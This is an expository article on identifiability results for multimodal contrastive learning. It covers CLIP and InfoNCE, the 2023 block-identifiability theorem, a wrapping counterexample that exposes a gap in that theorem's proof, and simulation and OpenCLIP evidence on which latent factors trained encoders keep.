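# Identifiability results for multimodal contrastive learning

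## Hidden variables, identifiability and contrastive training

An identifiability result is a theorem about when data determine the hidden variables that produced them. In machine learning, the question is whether a network trained on data alone finds those variables. A network trained on photographs receives pixels, without a list of the objects, positions and light sources behind them. It may recover that list, or it may learn some other description that fits the pixels equally well. In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on pairs of different kinds of observations, such as an image and its caption. They proved that, at the optimum of a common training method, the networks keep the hidden variables that both members of a pair share, up to an invertible transformation, and discard the rest.

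A *latent factor* is an unobserved variable, such as an object's position, that gives rise to observations. The *mixing function* f is the unknown map that turns latent factors z into an observation x = f(z). For a photograph, it covers everything between the scene and the pixels. Latent factors are *identifiable* if the data and the training objective determine them up to a stated ambiguity.

Statisticians define identifiability more strictly. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) call a model identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. A model of an ordinary biased coin is identifiable, because with enough flips the share of heads gives the bias. Their example of a model that is not identifiable is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution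 with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The share of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ = 1, σ = 1 and μ = 2, σ = 2 both give heads about 84% of the time. More flips or a better estimator cannot distinguish the two settings, because both produce the same distribution of heads and tails.

### Which ambiguities remain

Even good identifiability results leave the order and scale of the latent factors undetermined. A network that recovers an object's height and brightness may list brightness first, and an output may track the logarithm of an object's size instead of the size. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that linear mixing leaves only a sign and a constant multiplier undetermined for each factor, while nonlinear mixing allows any monotonic rescaling. Neither ambiguity does much harm, because each output still corresponds to one factor.

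Rewriting a whole block is a bigger concession. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) introduce the subject in *Position* with the example of colour, which can be described by its amounts of red, green and blue, or by its hue, saturation and value. Each triple determines the other, so no information is lost, but no single number in the second triple is the amount of red. Someone who receives a block in this form has all the information about the colour but still has to work out how the numbers encode the amount of red.

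### Why one view is not enough

The most common family of methods with identifiability guarantees is independent component analysis, which assumes that the latent factors are statistically independent and looks for a transformation of the data whose outputs are also independent. For linear mixing, this works as long as at most one factor is Gaussian. It fails with two or more because rotating a round Gaussian distribution leaves it unchanged.

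Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that the nonlinear problem always has infinitely many solutions unless the mixing function is restricted, and that these solutions differ by far more than order and scale. The argument builds on a construction by Georges Darmois from the early 1950s, which can be illustrated with a table of people's heights and weights. If we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height, the percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 in every height group, so they are independent of height. Together, height and percentile reproduce the original table exactly.

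But one could equally start from weight and take the height percentile among people of equal weight, or start from body mass index or almost any other blend of the two measurements. Each choice gives a different pair of independent variables that explains the data perfectly, so independence alone cannot identify the true factors. Knowing the true factors' distributions does not help either, because one can stretch each false factor until its distribution matches.

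This negative result applies to independent samples, where each observation comes from a fresh draw of the factors. Extra structure can avoid it, and Hyvärinen and colleagues review methods that use the order of a time series or an additional observed variable. A second view of the same scene can also provide this structure. In *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019) compare the two-view situation to a Rosetta Stone with only two texts. The reader knows neither language but does know that the texts report the same decree.

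In their model, two instruments record views of the same independent factors, and at least one adds noise that disturbs each factor separately. Blending the factors, as in the height and weight example, still gives independent variables in the first view, but the noise in the second view no longer disturbs each of those variables separately. This rules out the blends, so a network that learns to tell matching pairs of views from mismatched ones can recover each factor up to an invertible rescaling. The views must differ enough for this to work. An identical copy adds no information, and the formal condition fails even for plain Gaussian noise around the true value.

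### Contrastive learning and CLIP

*Contrastive learning* also relies on telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. It trains encoders (networks that turn an observation into a list of numbers) to give paired observations similar outputs and unpaired ones dissimilar outputs. The best-known case with two kinds of data is OpenAI's CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, with one encoder for images and another for texts. In a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each had more than a billion false pairings.

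OpenAI's team first tried to train a network to predict captions word by word. It learned slowly because people write many different things next to a picture. A simpler baseline, which predicted the words in a caption but ignored their order, learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) three times faster. Replacing prediction with the contrastive task made learning another four times more efficient. The contrastive task does not require the network to reproduce a caption's exact wording, much of which has nothing to do with the image.

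The usual loss for this task is InfoNCE, which scores how well the true partner is picked out from a batch. For image number i in a batch of K pairs it is

ℓ(i) = −ln [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

Here s(i, j) is the similarity between the output for image i and the output for caption j, and the sum runs over all K captions. The fraction is the probability that a guesser would assign to the true caption based on these similarities. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect that probability. CLIP computes the loss from image to caption and from caption to image, and averages the two.

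Daunhawer and colleagues define similarity as minus the squared distance between outputs, whereas CLIP uses the cosine of the angle between them. In a batch of two pairs at temperature 1, if the true partner's output coincides with the image's, its similarity is 0. If the false partner is at distance 1, its similarity is −1 and the loss per item is ln(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31. At distance 2, its similarity is −4 and the loss drops to ln(1 + e⁻⁴), about 0.02. If both encoders gave the same output for everything, true and false partners would be equally similar and the loss would be ln 2, about 0.69, the same as for guessing between the two at random.

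### Pulling together and spreading out

Writing the logarithm of the fraction as a difference splits the loss in two:

ℓ(i) = −s(i, i)/τ + ln Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ)

The first term falls as the two members of a pair move closer together, and the second falls as an image's output moves away from the captions in the batch, most of which belong to other images. In the example above, the first term was already zero, and the whole improvement from 0.31 to 0.02 came from the second.

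*Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) analyses the contrastive loss as the number of false partners goes to infinity. For outputs on a sphere, the loss, less a constant that grows with the number of false partners, converges to the sum of an alignment term and a uniformity term. Alignment is optimal exactly when paired observations get identical outputs. Uniformity is optimal when the outputs cover the sphere evenly, if some encoder can achieve this. The gap to the limit shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of false partners. The limit is an idealisation, because no encoder can reach both optima at once on a finite collection of images with random crops and recolourings. It is still useful, since encoders that Wang and Isola trained directly on measures of the two properties matched or beat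 those trained with the contrastive loss on later tasks.

Identifiability proofs use a close relative of this limit, the *alignment-entropy objective*. For two encoders g₁ and g₂, Daunhawer and colleagues write it as the average distance between g₁(x₁) and g₂(x₂), minus the average of the two outputs' entropies. Entropy measures how widely and evenly the outputs spread, and for outputs confined to a box it is highest when their distribution is uniform. This objective approximates InfoNCE, in which the sum over false partners acts as an estimate of entropy based on a smoothed distribution of the outputs. The theorem in the 2023 paper concerns the idealised objective, while the experiments train on InfoNCE.

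### Content and style

The direct predecessor of the 2023 theorem concerns pairs that come from a single image. In *data augmentation*, a program crops, recolours or flips an image to make a second version, and an encoder learns to give both versions similar outputs. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) examines which latent factors such an encoder keeps. It divides them into *content* factors, which take the same value in both members of every pair, and *style* factors, which influence both members but may differ between them.

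One mixing function f produces both versions, x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃), where c is the content, s the original style and s̃ the altered style. A random subset of the style factors changes in each pair, and every style factor must have some chance of changing, because one that never changed would count as content. The 2021 paper does not require the factors to be independent, as Gresele and colleagues do. Factors within a block may be correlated, and content may influence style, as when an object's class affects its colour.

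The tradeoff for that generality is block-wise ambiguity. Content is *block-identified* if the representation equals h(c) for some invertible function h. The representation then depends on the whole content block and nothing else, but it need not separate the individual factors. The theorem covers smooth encoders with as many outputs as there are content factors, all between 0 and 1. It states that any such encoder that minimises the alignment-entropy objective block-identifies content.

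If an encoder's output depended on style, some pairs with altered style would get different outputs, which would worsen alignment. An encoder that depends only on content avoids this problem and can use content to spread its outputs as widely as possible. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that maximal spread requires keeping all of the content. The argument for excluding style is fairly easy to accept, but the claim that all content is kept needs more care, because a function can spread its outputs perfectly evenly and still map two different inputs to the same output.

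In simulations with five content and five style factors, a regression from the learned representation explained 98 to 100% of the variance in content. It explained about 7% of the variance in style when the factors were independent, and 80% when style depended on content and factors within a block were correlated. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder learned style separately, because much of the style can then be predicted from the content. The number of encoder outputs matters more. With too few, the encoder kept only a mixture of the content, and with too many it also encoded style.

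Results on rendered images were less clear-cut. Each image showed an object from one of seven classes under a coloured spotlight, in front of a coloured background. Cropping or recolouring an image does not change the object's class, so class should be content in every case. Yet when small random crops were the only augmentation, a classifier predicted the class from the representation with just 14% accuracy, which is chance level for seven classes. The encoder had instead kept the background's hue almost perfectly. Class accuracy was 42% with recolouring alone and reached 100% only when crops and recolouring were combined, at which point the representation kept almost no information about the background's hue.

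In these theorems, "content" means whatever stays the same across the two views, whether or not a person would find it important in a picture. Whoever chooses the augmentations therefore also chooses the content, sometimes unintentionally. The failure with crops alone also shows a gap between theory and practice. The theorem assumes continuous factors, unlimited data and a perfect optimum, and real augmentations tend to alter several factors at once in ways the model does not allow for.

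The 2021 model does not fit images paired with captions, because it uses the same mixing function for both observations, and no single function renders a scene as pixels in one case and as a sentence in the other. The model also has no factors that affect only one observation, such as the angle of a lamp, which changes only the photograph, or the choice between two phrasings, which changes only the caption. These factors cannot be treated as style, because style in this model influences both observations. Gresele and colleagues had allowed a different mixing function for each view, but only with independent factors. Daunhawer and colleagues combined separate mixing functions with dependent factors, and added *modality-specific factors*, which influence only one modality.

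## The theorem, its proof and a gap in the proof

An image shows a green teapot, turned slightly to one side, near the left edge of the frame, and its caption is "A green teapot is on the left of the image." Daunhawer and colleagues built a dataset from pairs like this, and their model divides the factors behind each pair into four blocks.

| Factor | Block | Role in the image | Role in the caption |
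|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, position | content, c | outline and place in the frame | "teapot", "on the left" |
| Colour | style, s | exact hue | colour word, which may not match the hue |
| Rotation | image-specific, m₁ | angle of the object | none |
| Phrasing | text-specific, m₂ | none | choice of sentence |

Colour counts as style because the caption describes it only loosely. A program picks a palette at random and takes the nearest colour name from it, so one hue can get several names.

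The image comes from z₁ = (c, s, m₁) and the caption from z₂ = (c, s̃, m₂), where s̃ is a perturbed copy of s. The observations are x₁ = f₁(z₁) and x₂ = f₂(z₂), where the mixing functions f₁ and f₂ differ but are both smooth with smooth inverses. Content and style may have the same dependencies as in the 2021 model, but the modality-specific blocks m₁ and m₂ are independent of each other and of everything else.

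The theorem needs several further assumptions. Content must be exactly equal in both members of every pair. Style must change as in the 2021 model, where every style factor has some chance of changing and the possible new values include ones close to the original. All factors must be continuous, with a smooth joint density that is positive almost everywhere. The number of content factors, n, must be known, because each encoder outputs exactly n numbers. Finally, the encoders must reach the global minimum of the objective, not just a low loss.

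Captions fit some of these conditions poorly. If f₂ is invertible, the caption determines the exact position, but "on the left" covers a range of positions. "Teapot" names a category rather than a value on a continuous scale. In the mathematics below, shape is a number, such as how elongated the object is, and position is a fraction of the frame's width.

### What Theorem 1 claims

The alignment-entropy objective for the two encoders is

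L(g₁, g₂) = E‖g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)‖ − ½ [H(g₁(x₁)) + H(g₂(x₂))]

where E is the average over pairs and H is entropy. Theorem 1 concerns smooth encoders whose outputs all lie between 0 and 1. It states that any two such encoders that minimise L block-identify the content: g₁(x₁) = h₁(c) and g₂(x₂) = h₂(c), with h₁ and h₂ invertible. For the teapot, each encoder outputs a point in the unit square. That point should determine elongation and position exactly, and it should not depend on hue, rotation or phrasing.

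### The argument

The proof first shows that the minimum of L is zero. L cannot be negative, because distances are never negative and the entropy of a distribution on the unit square is at most zero, which only the uniform distribution reaches. L is zero for encoders that undo the mixing, keep the content and convert it to percentiles. Their first output is the object's percentile for elongation, and the second is its percentile for position among equally elongated objects. This is the Darmois construction from the height and weight example. The resulting points cover the square uniformly, and an image and its caption get the same point because they share the same content.

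Since zero is attainable, every optimal pair of encoders attains it. Their paired outputs must then be equal with probability one, and each encoder's outputs must be uniform on the square. The rest of the proof uses only these two facts.

Because paired outputs are equal, neither encoder's output can depend on modality-specific factors. If the image encoder's output changed when the teapot rotated, the caption encoder's output would stay the same, since rotation does not affect the caption, and the two outputs would differ over a whole range of rotations.

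Colour influences both observations, so excluding it from the encoders' output takes more care. Daunhawer and colleagues use an argument that von Kügelgen and colleagues made for a single encoder. If the output rose with hue near some value, it would differ between the two members of any pair with one hue just above that value and the other just below. The assumption about style changes gives such pairs positive probability. With two encoders, it is easier to hold the caption fixed. Slightly different hues can accompany the same caption, so the image encoder has to give the same output for all of them.

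That leaves a smooth function h from content to the unit square, with uniform output. The proof's conclusion that h is a bijection, meaning that each output comes from exactly one content, relies on a proposition from *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021). As von Kügelgen and colleagues quote it, the proposition covers differentiable maps between simply connected spaces, in which every loop can shrink to a point. Such a map is supposed to be a bijection if it turns one positive, finite density into another.

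h can send two regions of content to the same part of the square without doubling the probability there, if it also stretches each region to twice its area.

### Wrapping a square round a disc

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, study captions that omit or misstate parts of an image. An early version of their paper also inferred a bijection from uniformity. A later revision withdraws that inference and gives a counterexample.

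Let the content be u = (u₁, u₂), uniform on the unit square, and choose a whole number k of at least 2. The first map wraps the square k times round a disc of radius 1:

w(u₁, u₂) = (√u₁ cos 2πku₂, √u₁ sin 2πku₂)

So √u₁ is the distance from the centre and 2πku₂ is the angle. As u₂ runs from 0 to 1, the point circles the disc k times. The second map spreads the disc back over the square. For a point (v₁, v₂) in the disc it is

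r(v₁, v₂) = (½ + [v₁√(1 − v₁²) + arcsin v₁]/π, ½ + v₂/(2√(1 − v₁²)))

The first coordinate is the share of the disc's area to the left of the point, and the second is how far up its vertical chord the point lies. The counterexample is the map h = r∘w.

One can check that its output is uniform by tracking areas. The Jacobian determinant of w, the factor by which w scales small areas, is πk everywhere. The square divides into k strips, each 1/k wide in u₂. Each strip covers the disc once (apart from a line of zero area) and contributes a density of 1/(πk), so together they give 1/π, the uniform density on a disc of area π. The map r is one-to-one and shrinks every area by a factor of π, so the final output is uniform on the square. The output misses only the centre, which does not affect the distribution.

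Yet h gives the same output for (u₁, u₂) and (u₁, u₂ + 1/k). For example, with k = 2, an object with elongation 0.25 and position 0.125 maps to the point (0, 0.5) on the disc, and the output is (0.5, 0.75). Changing the position to 0.625 adds one full turn around the disc, which gives the same point and therefore the same output.

This example satisfies every assumption of Theorem 1. The content has two continuous factors with a smooth, positive density. The style and modality-specific factors can follow any distribution, and f₁ and f₂ can be any mixing functions, that the model allows. Each encoder inverts its own mixing function, applies h to the content and discards everything else. The encoders are smooth, have the right number of outputs, produce equal outputs for every pair and spread their outputs uniformly. Their loss is zero, so they are optimal, but each output corresponds to k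 different content values.

The failure also does not depend on uniform content. The proof's percentile construction turns any content distribution that the theorem covers into a uniform one, and h can be applied afterwards. With more than two content factors, h can wrap two of the percentiles and leave the others unchanged. So with two or more content factors, some optimal encoders do not block-identify them, and Theorem 1 as stated is false in those cases. The 2021 theorem for augmented images, which von Kügelgen and colleagues proved with the same proposition, fails in the same way.

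The problem does not arise with a single content factor, provided its density is positive throughout an interval. If a smooth function of one variable takes the same value twice, it must have zero slope somewhere in between. Outputs would then concentrate around the function's value at that point, so their distribution could not be uniform.

### Local recovery, and what would restore the full claim

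The counterexample does not affect the result that the other factors are excluded. In their revised paper, Cai and colleagues prove this result again for their own model, in which the factors behind an image may depend on one another in any way. They redraw the perturbed factors, a subset at a time, until none of the original values remain. The output stays the same throughout, so it cannot depend on those factors. They also assume that the conditional percentiles vary smoothly, which the 2023 proof derives from the smooth density.

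"Identifiability results for multimodal contrastive learning" proves that the content itself can be recovered locally, meaning that around almost every content there is a small neighbourhood in which different contents get different outputs. The proof uses Sard's theorem, by which a smooth map sends the points where its Jacobian determinant is zero to a set of zero volume. The outputs are uniformly distributed, so they land in that set with probability zero. The determinant is therefore nonzero at almost every content, and the map has a local inverse there.

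Local recovery can still leave a great deal undetermined. In the wrapping example, the output determines the elongation exactly but leaves k equally likely candidates for the position. The best possible prediction explains only 1/k² of the variance in position, or 25% for k = 2 and 1% for k = 10. Someone who already knew which strip the position was in could read off its exact value. All of these encoders have zero loss, so the objective does not penalise a large k. The objective alone does not determine whether training ever ends at such a solution.

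Cai and colleagues give one condition that restores the full claim. If the content fills a connected open region, and h is proper with a nonzero Jacobian determinant everywhere, then h is a bijection with a smooth inverse. A map is *proper* if the set of contents it sends into any compact part of the open output square is also compact. So as contents approach the edge of their range, their outputs must approach the edge of the square. The wrapping map is not proper, because it can send an object near the left edge of the frame to an output well inside the square.

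The 2023 proof does not establish that h is proper. Because the output is uniform, h cannot map a region to an area smaller than the region's probability, so the Jacobian condition holds wherever the content's density is positive. But nothing in the objective makes h proper. Making the content's range compact by including its edges does not help in this setting either, because a continuous h would then keep all outputs some distance from the edge of the square, and they could not be uniform on the whole square.

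One way to avoid the faulty proposition is to make the encoder invertible by design. Von Kügelgen and colleagues do this in a separate theorem for augmented images, where the encoder outputs all the factors and only the content outputs are aligned. Invertibility prevents the loss of information, so no entropy term is needed. They note that such architectures are hard to scale to high-dimensional data such as images.

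The main theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues does not depend on the proposition either. It assumes that the factors are uniform on a sphere, that a partner's factors scatter around the original's in a specific bell-shaped pattern, and that the encoder's similarity measure has the matching form. As the number of false partners grows, the contrastive loss approaches, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the one the encoder implies. The two distributions match at the minimum, so the encoder must preserve every angle between factors. It can therefore only rotate or reflect them, which rules out wrapping. This conclusion is stronger than block-identification, but it requires far more knowledge of how the data arose.

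### Why the objective is not the limit of InfoNCE

Even a repaired theorem would describe the optima of L, which only approximates the InfoNCE loss that people train on. Cai and colleagues work out what InfoNCE actually tends to as batches grow, for a temperature of 1 and a similarity of minus the squared distance. Write a and b for the outputs of a matching image and caption, and a′ and b′ for outputs from unrelated pairs. Once the logarithm of the batch size is subtracted, the two-way loss tends to

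E‖a − b‖² + ½ E ln E′ exp(−‖a − b′‖²) + ½ E ln E′ exp(−‖a′ − b‖²)

where E′ averages over the unrelated outputs. The distance is now squared, which matters little when paired outputs coincide. The larger change is that two kernel averages have replaced the entropies. Each one measures how crowded the outputs are around a given point, but it blurs them with a bell curve of fixed width. At temperature 1 that curve has a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is wide compared with a square of side 1.

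Cai and colleagues conclude that the two objectives need not share the same optima. A calculation with one content factor and outputs between 0 and 1 shows that the optima can differ. If paired outputs coincide and are uniform, the limit of InfoNCE is about −0.15. If half of the outputs are at 0 and the other half at 1, it is about −0.38, which is better. A smooth encoder cannot jump from 0 to 1, but a steep one can come as close to this as desired. The limit of InfoNCE is therefore lower here when the content is squeezed into two clumps, whereas L is lower when it is spread evenly. A lower temperature narrows the bell curve and brings the kernel averages closer to entropies.

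CLIP's outputs lie on a sphere, where Wang and Isola showed that an even spread does minimise the corresponding term. The two-clump solution therefore does not carry over to CLIP. Theorem 1 does not carry over either, because it assumes outputs in a box and exactly one output per content factor. It is still an open question what an optimum of CLIP's own loss preserves.

### More than two views

Additional views can isolate smaller groups of factors. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, allow any number of views, each of which depends on a subset of the factors. They compare this to medical tests, where an X-ray shows a broken bone, an MRI scan shows damage to nearby tissue, and a blood sample shows an infection. They define content separately for each set of views, as the factors that influence every view in the set. In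 their running example with six factors and four views, the first two views share four factors, while all four share only two.

The first theorem concerns the content shared by one set of views. Its objective adds up the distances between the encoder outputs for every pair of views and subtracts the entropy of each encoder's output. Applying this to every set of views would require a separate group of encoders for each set, so a further theorem uses one encoder per view and selectors that pick out the outputs for each shared block. This theorem also drops the assumption that the number of content factors is known, by preferring solutions that share as many outputs as possible.

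The proof by Yao and colleagues has the same gap as the 2023 proof. They infer uniform outputs from maximal entropy, and invertibility from uniform outputs, citing Zimmermann and colleagues for the second inference. The wrapping map is a counterexample to their first theorem. If all the views share two factors and every encoder wraps them in the same way, the encoders minimize the objective without recovering the content. Their theorem for single encoders with selectors fails in the same way when there are only two views.

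But their framework also suggests a way around the gap, because a block of one factor cannot be wrapped. Suppose that the image shares only the teapot's position with a motion sensor and only its shape with a touch sensor. If both factors are continuous, with densities that are positive throughout an interval, encoders trained on each pair recover that pair's shared factor up to an invertible rescaling. Together, the two recovered factors determine the whole block that the image shares with its caption. This also separates position from shape, which Theorem 1 does not guarantee.

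## Experiments with known factors, and evidence from trained CLIP models

The proof does not establish whether training reaches an optimum that recovers the content in full or one that wraps it. Daunhawer and colleagues ran relevant simulations in which they generated the latent factors themselves, so they could check a trained encoder's output against the true values.

Each simulated pair starts from 20 Gaussian factors: five for content, five for style and five specific to each modality. In most versions, every style factor has a 75% chance of receiving extra noise in the second member of the pair. The mixing functions are two different invertible neural networks with random weights. The researchers trained the encoders on InfoNCE for 300,000 steps, with 6,144 pairs per batch, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They then fitted a nonlinear regression to predict the true factors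 from an encoder's output. Its R² on new data is the share of the factors' variance that it predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

The versions differ in how the factors depend on one another. Factors within a block may be correlated, and the average style may shift with the content. The table shows the scores for a 75% chance of style change. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers shuffled the content.

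| Dependence | Content | Style | Style after shuffling content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Within blocks | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Style on content | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

The modality-specific factors scored 0.00 in every version. When Daunhawer and colleagues removed them from the simulation, the lowest content score rose from 0.95 to 0.99, so these factors seem to make learning somewhat harder even though the encoders discard them.

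### Shuffling the content

As in the 2021 simulations, a high style score may only reflect how well content predicts style. To test this, Daunhawer and colleagues trained encoders for 3,000,000 steps, then shuffled the content factors among the pairs in a batch before generating the test observations. Each pair kept its own style, so style no longer depended on content. If an encoder uses only content, no regression can predict style from its output in this test.

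With causal dependence alone, the style score fell from 0.87 to 0.03, so nearly all of the earlier score had come through the content. With correlations within blocks, it was still 0.50, or 0.39 when style also depended on content. In the last case, the regression also recovered 28% of the variance in the original content, which remained in the observations only through the style it had influenced.

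Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to the lower effective dimensionality of correlated content. Five strongly correlated factors vary mostly along a few directions, so the encoder can capture most of their variation with fewer than its five outputs. The remaining outputs can encode style, which helps identify the true partner because each style factor has a one in four chance of staying the same between partners.

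This is a plausible account of the training, but the theorem predicts otherwise. Unless the correlations are perfect, every optimum of the idealised alignment-entropy objective excludes style. The encoders must therefore have either stopped short of an optimum or reached an optimum of InfoNCE that is not an optimum of the idealised objective.

### Did any run wrap the content?

The content scores show whether training ended at the two-to-one solution from the counterexample. Suppose that an encoder wraps a factor that is uniform between 0 and 1. Each output then fits two values that lie half a unit apart. The best guess is the midpoint, which is always off by 1/4, so the mean squared error is 1/16. The variance of the factor is 1/12, which gives the 25% limit mentioned earlier:

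R² = 1 − (1/16)/(1/12) = 0.25

The simulated factors are Gaussian, and the reported score is an average over five of them. If an encoder wraps the percentile of one factor, the best possible score for that factor is about 0.34, and the average over the five is about 0.87. More turns around the disc would lower the score further. The runs with uncorrelated content scored between 0.98 and 1.00, so they did not end at such a solution. For correlated content, a score of 0.95 is weaker evidence against wrapping, because the other content factors help a regression predict the wrapped one.

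The theorem does not explain this success. Wrapped and unwrapped encoders are equally good under the idealised objective, so the preference for one over the other must come from the networks, the training procedure or the difference between that objective and InfoNCE.

### Rendered objects and their captions

The dataset behind the teapot example, Multimodal3DIdent, provides a more realistic test. The object has one of seven shapes, one of three horizontal positions and one of three vertical positions. Its hue is continuous, and each horizontal position has its own third of the colour range. The three palettes contain 10, 148 and 949 colour names. The spotlight and background vary only in the image, and each caption uses one of five phrasings.

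After training on 125,000 pairs, the encoders represented shape and position well if they had at least three or four outputs. They mostly discarded the image-specific factors, however many outputs they had. With more outputs than they needed for shape and position, they also encoded the object's colour. The link between colour and position explains some of this, but encoders with more than four outputs also encoded colour in a version where the factors were independent.

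This is probably because the content is discrete. Seven shapes and nine positions make only 63 combinations, so a batch of 256 pairs contains about four pairs with each combination. Colour often distinguishes pairs that have the same content, because the caption roughly describes the colour.

Further simulations fit this explanation. When Daunhawer and colleagues made the five content factors discrete, the encoders always kept the content, but they also kept much of the style if each content factor had few possible values. They kept less of the style as the number of values per factor rose from three to ten, which raises the number of combinations of content values from 243 to 100,000. With continuous content and discrete style or modality-specific factors, predictions of content scored at least 0.99 and predictions of the discrete factors stayed at chance. The researchers also rendered pairs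 of teapot images, one in rubber and one in metal, using only continuous factors. When those factors were independent, the encoders discarded the colours even when they had more outputs than the content required.

From the caption encoder's output, a classifier identified which of the five phrasings a caption used with 48 to 80% accuracy, against 20% by chance. This result is harder to explain, because phrasing has no counterpart in the image and so cannot help match captions to images. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute it to phrasing being discrete, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But discrete modality-specific factors caused no such problem in the simulation with continuous content, so discreteness cannot be the whole explanation. The classifier may also have picked up differences in the output that are too small to affect the loss much.

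Encoder size matters because the theorem assumes that the number of content factors is known. Daunhawer and colleagues tried to estimate this number by training encoders of different sizes and looking for a bend in the curve of loss on held-out pairs. In the simulation, the bend was clear and at the correct value, five. For Multimodal3DIdent, the estimate was between two and four. The true number is three, so an encoder with two outputs would lose some of the content.

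### Captions that omit or alter facts

Captions on the web leave out most of what a picture shows and get some of the rest wrong. Cai and colleagues simulated both faults with ten semantic factors, which a caption could in principle describe. They controlled which factors the caption covered and which of those it sometimes altered.

In one setting, the captions covered eight of the ten factors and often altered two of the eight. When the factors were independent, a nonlinear regression scored 0.96 to 0.99 on each of the six factors that the captions described accurately, and at most 0.01 on each of the other four. Scores for individual factors rule out wrapping more directly than an average does. When the factors depended on one another, the scores for the omitted and altered factors rose to between 0.53 and 0.68. Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they paired real photographs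 of objects with seven discrete factors with captions made from templates.

Extra outputs did little harm when the captions omitted a factor completely. With five outputs for three independent factors, the omitted factors scored no more than 0.04. In Multimodal3DIdent, the outputs encoded colour because the captions contained some information about it.

Omitting a factor from the captions can even be useful. Cai and colleagues trained a classifier on the image representations and then changed the distribution of two of the ten factors at test time. The classifier was more accurate under this change when the captions omitted or altered the right factors. Without the change, captions that covered more factors led to better predictions.

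### OpenCLIP and the captions it learned from

To see whether caption coverage matters in practice, Cai and colleagues examined two OpenCLIP models, which are openly available versions of CLIP. Both were trained on LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They chose 146 concepts in 15 groups, collected up to 200 Flickr photographs of each, and counted how many LAION captions mention each concept. On average, a colour appears in 2.16% of captions, an everyday object in 1.63%, a photo-editing effect such as sepia in about 0.01%, and a stereotype such as "gangster look" in 0.0003%.

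Each model then had to match every photograph to one of the concept names in its group without further training, a task called zero-shot classification. Both models did better on animals and objects than on emotions and character traits, which captions seldom mention.

This agrees with the theory, but Cai and colleagues note that it is only a correlation. A cow is easier to recognise in a photograph than a "deserving" person, regardless of how often captions mention either. Concepts that captions rarely mention may also be rare in the pictures. The theory concerns how often a caption mentions something that its image shows, which a count over all captions does not measure. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that zero-shot performance rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency in the training data, even when those data are entirely synthetic. Rarity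 alone could therefore account for much of the difference between the groups.

A better test changes the captions and leaves the images alone. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) did this with images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes. They trained five models on captions that always mentioned one factor, a different one for each model. Each model's representation became biased towards the factor its captions always mentioned. They also trained CLIP models on 12 million image-caption pairs from the web, and cutting half of each caption made those models worse at finding the right match.

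Schrodi and colleagues also rule out overall word frequency as the reason CLIP models favour objects over attributes, because captions in LAION-2B, a larger web collection, mention attributes more often than objects. The bias depends instead on how likely a caption is to mention something that the picture shows. An image encoder has no access to the caption, so it does best to give most weight to the details that captions are likely to mention. The theorem only sorts factors into those the encoders keep and those they exclude, but real captions mention most things only some of the time, and trained models seem to represent them to a degree that matches how often they are mentioned when shown.

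### Why CLIP confuses word order and relations

CLIP also makes mistakes about things that captions do state. Each example in the Winoground benchmark has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that CLIP-style models match the captions to the images only slightly better than chance. Yet swapping the colors of a black animal and a white one would change both the picture and an accurate caption, so which animal has which color ought to count as content.

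Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, try to reconcile this with the theory. They extend the 2023 model to treat a caption as a sequence of tokens (words or phrases) instead of a single vector. They claim full recovery of the shared factors, as in the original theorem, and the wrapping map is a counterexample to that claim too. They mainly argue that some text encoders are "pseudo-optimal", meaning that they reach the same loss as an ideal encoder but give the same output for a correct caption and for one with words swapped, replaced or added. Because the loss is the same, the objective doesn't favor the ideal encoder. A pseudo-optimal encoder might not distinguish "a white cat and a black dog play" from "a white dog and a black cat play", or "flowers" from "no flowers".

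This can hold only for incorrect captions that almost never occur in the training data. Suppose the data includes pictures of white dogs with black cats, along with accurate captions. The ideal image encoder gives these pictures different outputs from pictures of white cats with black dogs. A text encoder that gives the two captions the same output must fail to match at least one kind of picture, which raises the loss. The argument therefore explains errors on unfamiliar captions better than it explains a general insensitivity to word order.

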